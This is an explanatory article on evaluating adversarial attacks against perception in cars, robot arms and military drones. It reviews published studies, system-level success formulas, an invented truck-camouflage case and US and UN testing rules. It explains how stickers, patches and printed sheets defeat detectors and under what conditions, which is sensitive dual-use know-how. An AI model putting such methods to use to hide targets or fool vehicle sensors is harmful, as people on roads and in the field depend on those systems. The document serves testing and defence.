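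The original attacks' score of zero also depended on the car's settings. At 35 mph with hard braking (6 m/s²), the original FTE attack caused no violations with the tracker settings of either Apollo or Autoware, another open-source driving system. With gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack hid it almost completely and the detector often missed even the clean sign.

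Attacks on other objects could also cause harm without SysAdv. When the pedestrian wore a published T-shirt pattern, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

The SysAdv results come from simulation, and the attackers knew the detectors' internals. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 findings as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware.

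### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three attacks on four popular consumer car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the study at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. The paper labels the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both.

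The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so they computed the patterns on two public detectors. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five sign-recognition functions three times each, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. The cars recognised the clean signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attackers had not used to compute the patterns. The comparison is approximate because the earlier figures came from research detectors, while the new one is based on whole approaches by commercial cars.

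The two successful combinations hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One used RP₂, which had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers (18.9%). FTE had the highest (89.8%) and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. Success on research detectors therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on a car.

Three runs can't measure a success rate precisely. If all three fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 63%, and if all three succeed, the lower limit is 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results because the outcomes never varied within a combination, but three runs are too few to establish that. They also note that three runs of all 14 signs took more than two hours per car and the light would have changed during a much longer test.

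Of the 14 signs, 2 were clean and 12 were adversarial. None had harmless stickers as a control, so the net attack success against C2 is unknown.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all the cars sold by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software.

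The signs on the roof were temporary, so no map could have included them, and map data can't be the reason the attacks failed. At a public junction, a map might supply a stop sign that the camera had missed, and an evaluator could mistake this for robust perception.

### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 responded every time as though the sign were still there. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores a sign and its location until the car has passed that location, however long this takes. Ordinary tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

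| Car and function | Attack combinations that worked | Remembered the hidden sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memorisation makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single detection during the approach defeats the attack. The results give only weak support to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it may be a major reason for the low success rate. Every attack on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only function that any attack defeated, C2's stop-sign function, did have it. The attacks may have failed mainly because patterns computed on public detectors didn't fool the cars' own networks.

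The effect of memorisation is still important for interpreting frame-level results. The paper gives one measure for hiding a sign and another for making a false one appear:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1-g_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here *d* is the distance from which the system detects a clean sign. This distance is divided into *n* equal bands. In band *i*, *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in which the hiding attack succeeds and *g*ᵢ is the share in which the false sign appears. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the time it needs to detect and memorise a sign. The car travels *vt* in that time, so the whole approach contains *d*/(*vt*) detection moments.

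Suppose an approach has 10 independent detection moments. An attack that hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each moment has to succeed all ten times, which happens in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. A false sign has to appear only once, so a probability of 10% at each moment is enough for it to appear in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches.

The gap between frame-level and system-level results was also large for attacks on the detectors for which they were computed.

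| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | System-level success (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 57% | 7% |
| SIB | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 48% | 5% |

SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. Its per-frame success rate was only about a third of the hiding version's, but its system-level success rate was 88%, compared with 45% for the hiding version. Ranking the two by missed or false frames in a test would put them in the wrong order.

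These system-level figures were calculated, not observed in cars, and they depend heavily on *t*. The memory test shows that one second is enough, but the cars may need less. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP₂ a success rate of about 15% if *t* is one second and 2% if it is half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

The rooftop test may also have understated how well hiding attacks would work at road speeds. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to memorise it, the approach contains about 22 one-second intervals at 5 mph but fewer than 4 at 30 mph. An attack that works in 90% of intervals would then hide the sign throughout 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

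### When frames are correlated

In practice, the moments within one approach are not independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, the chance of hiding the sign over the whole approach would be 90%, the same as at a single moment, and the chance of creating a false sign would stay at 10%.

Real results usually fall in between. Suppose a sticker hides the sign at every moment in 80% of approaches, perhaps because the light is favourable, and at half the moments in the other 20%. The sign is still hidden at 90% of moments on average, but it stays hidden throughout about 80% of approaches, not 35%. Similarly, if a false sign appears at half the moments in 20% of approaches and never in the rest, it appears at 10% of moments on average, and the attack succeeds in about 20% of approaches, not 65%.

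An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by recording whole approaches and counting how many contain at least one detection long enough for the car to memorise the sign. This takes more approaches, but it measures the outcome directly.

If a sticker makes the system read one speed limit as another, the result depends on how the system's memory handles conflicting readings. The attack has to work close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, and far away if the first reading stays.

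Systems without an explicit memory may behave differently. *AD²* (2026) describes closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving networks in CARLA. Disturbing the images intermittently was enough to make the networks drive significantly worse.

### Good perception scores can hide a crash

A car can be unsafe even if its perception scores well. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues looked for small errors in the object list that would make a car crash. They tested two planners in a total of five CARLA scenarios, including overtaking a parked car and turning left across traffic.

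The search begins by deleting one vehicle from the object list for the whole run. If this causes a crash, it looks for the shortest gap in detection that still causes one. It then restores some of the missing detections and adds small errors in position and direction. It keeps a change only if the perception score improves and the car still crashes.

In the left turn, the program found a run that ended in a crash with only 1 missed detection, 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 cm. The run's nuScenes detection score, which combines detection precision with errors in properties such as position and direction, was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful runs scored higher than a leading camera-lidar detector did on 99% of a set of recorded scenes. The errors were concentrated in the moments when the car was close to another vehicle, so they barely affected the average over the whole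 run.

The task was less fragile when the car only had to follow another vehicle in its lane. The search still left at least 63 missed detections, and the perception scores were lower.

Such crashes may rarely happen by accident. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system so that it survived 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario. When they made small random changes to the harmful errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared. But they couldn't calculate the total probability of all such errors, so they couldn't show that it was acceptably low.

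Because the errors were written directly into the object list, it remains unclear whether a sticker or laser could produce them. An adversary would need very precise control to cause a 6 cm error at the right moment. Evaluators should replay the measured errors through the planner, including their timing, and report errors near a possible collision separately from the average.

### Does physical motion absorb errors?

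Machines respond gradually to commands, so a brief error may do little harm. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second loses only about 2 km/h. But an error that lasts longer can change what the sensors record next and lead to further errors.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used patches to attack networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. They suggest that smoothing the arm's path and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for wrong decisions on a real robot, but they didn't measure this. The success rates they label "physical" come from a simulator, with patches computed from real-world footage. In their few trials on a real robot, every task failed.

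In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same five tasks in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. They placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm in the robot's workspace and used two control networks. The last column is the fall in the success rate divided by the success rate without the ball.

| Network | Setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Share of successes lost |
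|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Simulation | 58% | 27% | 54% |
| RDT | Real robot | 43% | 18% | 59% |
| Pi0 | Simulation | 76% | 37% | 51% |
| Pi0 | Real robot | 60% | 28% | 53% |

Yang and colleagues report that the attack kept 81% to 82% of its simulated effect on the real robot, measured as the drop in success rate in percentage points. But the real robot also succeeded less often than the simulated one without the ball. As a share of the success rate without the ball, the drop was slightly larger on the real robot than in simulation, so the results give no sign that the robot's mechanics absorbed the errors. The results don't include a plain ball as a control.

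In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a real robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an adversarial patch and in 5 of 20 with one. Physical motion may still smooth out isolated errors, but these patches stayed in view and could affect one decision after another.

### The laboratory copy and the fielded unit

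Evaluators often test a copy of the software on a workstation, with a new camera and plenty of computing power. The fielded unit can differ in ways that change the result of an attack.

| Difference | Possible effect | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | Changes which patterns cause an error | Run the same clean and attacked images through both versions |
| Processor | Skips frames or adds delay under load | Log timing on a hot, fully loaded unit |
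| Camera firmware | Alters exposure, noise removal or sharpening | Film the adversarial object again after a change |
| Lens wear | Scatters light or blurs the image | Include used units, not just new ones |
| Software update | Replaces the network, thresholds or memory | Repeat the old attacks, then compute new ones |

Compression often means storing each of a network's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which allows only 256 values. The rounding may barely affect results on clean images but still change the outcome for an attacked sign whose score is close to the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a detection into a miss. Rounding can also remove information that an attack algorithm needs, so an attack computed on the compressed network may fail even if the network is vulnerable. Evaluators should also compute attacks on the uncompressed version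 and try them on the fielded unit.

Differences in processor or camera between the tested unit and the fielded one can cancel or strengthen an attack. If a slower chip skips every second frame, a tracker that needs four detections in a row takes twice as long to accept a sign. A worn lens may blur away the fine detail of an adversarial pattern, but it may also make the clean sign harder to detect. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the clean and control runs on the fielded unit as well as the attack.

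Mechanical condition also matters. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) reports that a robot's movements often differ from its commands, and that these errors vary between robots and operating conditions. The study included two arms of the same make with different histories of use. In a car, worn brakes can change the distances at which an attack matters. If braking falls from 6 to 5 m/s², the stopping distance from 30 mph grows from 15 to 18 metres, and a car that detects a sign at 16 metres can no longer stop before reaching it.

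Testing one unit can't show how much units vary. Testing three randomly chosen units still leaves a 73% chance of missing a weakness that affects one unit in ten. It helps to choose units that differ in age, mileage and production batch, and to record each unit's exact software and firmware versions.

Updates can make a result obsolete without any visible change to the vehicle. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful stop-sign attacks to C2's manufacturer, so another car of the same model may now respond differently.

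## Using the results in a decision to field a system

A commander or regulator who has to approve a system usually reads a report on its tests rather than studying the images and logs. A result such as "the attack failed in 59 of 60 passes" can support a decision only if the report also specifies the system, attack and conditions tested.

### An invented case: hiding a truck from a drone

An army wants to know whether a printed sheet on a truck's roof can hide the truck from a reconnaissance drone, whose camera software uses a detection network to mark trucks for an operator. The adversary has a copy of the network and may use one sheet up to 1 metre square. In dry daylight, from 40 to 80 metres up, the sheet must not hide the truck on more than 10% of the passes in which the drone would otherwise have found it.

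The evaluators computed 40 sheets in simulation, showed the best five to the drone's camera on a screen, and tested the best of those at a range. The table gives the results for that sheet and for a plain one of the same size. "High sun" means the sun is more than 30° above the horizon. The table has no low-sun row for the bench because a screen is too dim to reproduce the glare.

| Test | Sun | Attackable cases | Misses, plain sheet | Misses, adversarial sheet |
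|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | High | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 100 (5%) |
| Simulation | Low | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 360 (18%) |
| Bench | High | 200 | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| Range | High | 60 | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Range | Low | 12 | 1 (8%) | 3 (25%) |

These results show that the drone is not safe in all conditions, because the sheet hid the truck four times on the range. They also do not cover flight in rain or at night.

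"Acceptable within stated limits" is a fair conclusion when the sun is high. If the 60 passes were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the sheet's success rate is 7.7%, which is below the permitted 10%.

For a low sun, the conclusion should be "not shown". The upper limit is 53%, so the drone hasn't met the requirement. It hasn't clearly failed either, since a sheet with a true success rate of 10% would have about an 11% chance of hiding the truck in at least three of 12 passes. But the simulation also gave a rate above 10%, so the commander should assume that the sheet works in a low sun until further passes show otherwise.

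The requirement covered all dry daylight, but the evidence supports only part of it. Whether that part is useful depends on the mission. An adversary who learns that the system is weak at dawn can move trucks then, and a rule against flying at dawn would protect those trucks rather than the drone's users.

The commander also needs the results without any sheet. The crew flew 66 clean passes in a high sun to get 60 attackable cases, and 20 in a low sun to get 12. The drone therefore missed an uncovered truck 9% of the time in a high sun and 40% of the time in a low one, so low sun is a serious problem for this drone even without an attack.

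### What the report should contain

The table shows what a usable report on the drone would contain.

| Part of the report | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Claim | With a high sun in dry weather, from 40 to 80 m, the tested sheet hides a detectable truck on at most 10% of passes |
| Configuration | Drone model, camera, lens, camera firmware, detection software and its settings, all with version numbers |
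| Real components | Simulation: detection software only. Bench: also the camera and onboard computer. Range: everything, including the truck and sheet |
| Operational envelope of the attack | More effective in a low sun; unknown below 40 m, above 80 m, in rain and at night |
| Controls | Passes with no sheet and with a plain sheet, with the counts for each |
| Uncertainty | Upper limit of 7.7%, based on one truck and one printed copy of the sheet |
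| Validation evidence | Simulated and physical results for the same 72 cases, none of which helped to adjust the simulator |
| Attacks not tried | The other four bench-tested sheets outdoors; camouflage nets, decoys, lasers and tampering with the training data |

The list of untried attacks matters because a reader may otherwise assume the evaluators tried everything plausible. The validation entry should include a verdict table so readers can see whether simulated and physical failures occurred in the same cases.

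Some test results would help an adversary. US defence rules require testers to protect simulation reports that reveal an exploitable weakness, so the most useful parts of a report may stay secret. A public summary can still give the configuration, the number of runs and the kinds of attack without including the attack pattern.

### What US defence rules require

The US Department of Defense publishes manuals that set out what it requires and guidebooks that describe how to meet those requirements (Jordan and Sparrow, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025).

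The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing checks how well it survives attack and destroys its targets. The manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include evasion, which it defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. A sheet that hides a truck from a drone fits this definition. Adversarial attacks are optional in tests of the AI model alone.

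The manual requires adversarial tests of military perception systems that undergo survivability testing, but it leaves most of their content open. It sets no number of runs or pass mark, and it doesn't require evasion attacks to use physical objects, so a test team might argue that altered image files are enough. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whose test procedures the department considers immature, so it probably doesn't cover a drone that uses a generative model to interpret its images.

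*DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for accrediting simulations, including hardware-in-the-loop benches, when their results replace live data needed for operational or live-fire tests. The test organisation accredits a simulation for a particular use, and only after it has been validated in the part of the operational envelope where its results will be used. Data used to build or adjust a simulation can't also be used to validate it.

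In the drone case, the high-sun passes could therefore help accredit the simulation for a high sun but not for a low one. Accrediting it for an altitude of 120 metres would also be difficult. The manual allows evaluators to extrapolate from physical laws if they quantify the uncertainty. Geometry gives the number of pixels the sheet covers from 120 metres, but no physical law predicts how the network will respond to them. Where live data is missing, the manual suggests alternatives such as sensitivity analysis and expert review, and warns that the gap may prevent accreditation.

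Simulation reports must state their assumptions, limitations and uncertainty, and the live data used for validation. Validation reports must also estimate systematic errors separately from random ones, because more runs reduce only the random ones. If the simulated sheet is too sharp, running 20,000 passes instead of 2,000 will make the result more precise but won't correct the error caused by the sharpness.

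Both manuals took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026, lists no changes to either.

The Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still changing the system, are advisory. The one on autonomous systems recommends repeated tests with varied attacks and warns that testers' assumptions about the adversary may be wrong. It also recommends writing down the tolerated risk before deployment.

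The guidebook on AI-enabled systems is in its first edition, and the Department of Defense plans to say more about accrediting data and models in later editions. Jordan and Sparrow list questions that remain difficult, including whether testers can characterise a model's worst-case performance well enough to support accreditation.

### What the rules for road vehicles require

UN and EU rules assess the credibility of virtual test tools, meaning whether a regulator can rely on a manufacturer's simulated results. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible has an annex on this (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The assessment covers what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the system being assessed.

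The EU has had separate rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles since 2022 (EUR-Lex). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance that includes an appendix on credibility assessment (JRC).

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving. One part is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as covering vehicles including cars, vans, lorries and buses. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official expected the rules to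 enter into force in January 2027.

The proposal for the global regulation called for virtual, track and real-world tests, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A proposed amendment would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool (GlobalAutoRegs). In September, UN working groups were still revising the accompanying guidance, which explains the credibility framework for simulations but adds no obligations (GlobalAutoRegs).

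| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Adversarial tests of perception |
|---|---|---|
| US manual on testing AI-enabled systems | In force | Required in survivability and lethality tests, optional for the model alone |
| US manual on accrediting simulations | In force | Not its subject; governs simulations used in such tests |
| US guidebooks on developmental testing | Advisory | Recommended |
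| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted, entry into force expected in January 2027 | Not mentioned in the published summaries |
| UN and EU credibility assessments | In use for driver assistance and fully automated vehicles | Not their subject; they assess the test tools |

A vehicle's approval is not evidence that anyone has tried to deceive its cameras. Buyers who care about such attacks should ask the manufacturer for tests that cover them.

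A credibility assessment can also miss the part of a simulation that matters most for an attack. ISO's final draft standard for assessing virtual test environments excludes the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. An environment could therefore satisfy the standard even if its camera model blurs away an adversarial pattern, unless someone validates that model separately.

Regulators are considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. After a workshop in May 2026, they still had to agree on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

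### Simulate first, or go to the field early?

People who test these systems disagree about where to spend limited time and money. Those who favor simulation point out that an evaluator can run thousands of combinations of light, distance and attack, including ones that would endanger people on a range. Sometimes simulation is the only option, and the Department of Defense's rules list the lack of a real enemy system as one reason to simulate a threat.

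Preparation also makes field trials safer. Before test flights of a drone controlled by a neural network, experts used a structured analysis on paper, not a simulation, to identify how the drone and its human operators could get into dangerous situations. According to the Department of Defense, they found 50 safety-critical problems that the mandatory safety reviews had missed, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

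The case for early field trials is that a simulation includes only what someone thought to model. In the Passat study, disturbances that looked mild on recordings made the car fail on the road. In the Alaska trials, drones had navigation and engine trouble that no image test would have revealed. A long laboratory campaign may also be out of date before it ends if the adversary changes decoys every few weeks.

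The Pentagon is now leaning towards field performance as the basis for deciding which autonomous systems to adopt widely. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the military's adoption of these systems. West and Strasiser write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale".

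Combat is the most realistic test but a poor way to measure deception. Someone may later find the wreckage of a decoy that drew an attack, but when a pattern hides a truck, the drone records an empty road and nobody learns of the miss. Combat also has no clean or control passes. Exercises can include them if the organisers plan for them, as DARPA's SABER programme tries to do by comparing performance with and without an attack.

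Much of the disagreement is about how common the unmodelled failures are. A fault that affects one pass in ten has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 22 independent passes, which take about two hours of range time at five minutes a pass. A fault that affects one pass in a thousand needs 2,302 passes for the same chance, or about 24 eight-hour days. Early field trials are therefore a quick way to find common faults that nobody modelled. Simulation is the only practical way to search for rare faults, but it finds only those its models can produce.

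A sensible plan is to spend a day or two on the range as soon as the system can run safely, trying a few crude attacks without estimating a rate. The evaluators can then add whatever went wrong to the simulation, search widely with the updated simulation, and return to the range for the passes that support the final claim. If the first range days reveal nothing missing from the simulation, more of the remaining budget can go to simulation. If they reveal several surprises, another early trial is probably more useful than another 10,000 simulated cases.

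### When results expire

A test result can become obsolete even if the system hasn't changed, because the adversary may have found a new attack. The Department of Defense's AI manual requires the program manager to set criteria for further testing after fielding. The test strategy must also list the measures to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change, and include a plan to monitor changes in the design or environment.

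To decide which tests to repeat, evaluators can trace the signal from the scene to the system's final action and find the first component that changed. Results that depend on that component are no longer reliable, but measurements from earlier in the chain usually still hold.

| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Every detection result, with or without an attack | Replay recordings from the range, compute new attacks, then fly the strongest |
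| New sensor or firmware | The recorded images and every detection based on them | Validation of the simulated sensor, then bench and range tests |
| New attack | The claim about what the adversary can do | The new attack with its own control and a few clean passes |
| New place of use | The clean detection rate and the simulation's validation | Clean, control and adversarial passes in similar surroundings |
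| New planning or control software | The behaviour of the whole system | Closed-loop tests, with the measured perception errors |

Replaying recordings is the easiest check to run after retraining, and a new miss is a good reason to stop the update. A replay with no new misses is weaker evidence for going ahead, because the recordings show a sheet that the evaluators computed against the old network. If that sheet no longer works, the adversary may only need to compute another against the new network.

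Small changes also need a check, but repeating the full campaign after every update is impractical when software changes monthly. Evaluators can set a rule in advance, such as replaying all recordings after each update and returning to the range if any result changes, the network has been retrained or six months have passed. For the drone, a new range test could re-establish the 10% limit if the sheet never hides the truck in 29 independent attackable passes. That test takes about a day, plus the time to compute and print a new sheet.

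A new location can matter as much as new software. A drone tested over a sandy range may later see trucks on dark asphalt or under trees, where the printed sheet used in the attack may stand out more or less. If the surroundings differ only slightly, a dozen passes without the sheet can reveal an obvious problem, but renewing the claim about the attack takes as many passes with the sheet as before.

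Test results for an earlier software version can apply again if a system returns to that version, provided that the hardware, place of use and known attacks have not changed. The manual calls for testers to support going back to earlier versions when a fielded system performs badly, so it makes sense to keep each version's test report with it.

Monitoring can trigger a retest, but ordinary logs don't record the objects that a system missed. Users can check for misses by occasionally driving one of their own trucks, with and without a sheet, through an area that the drone is watching. The Department of Defense recommends that red teams keep attacking autonomous systems after fielding.

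It is unclear how consistently AI systems are monitored after deployment. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. But without monitoring, a project could keep relying on a test report long after the system or its surroundings had changed.
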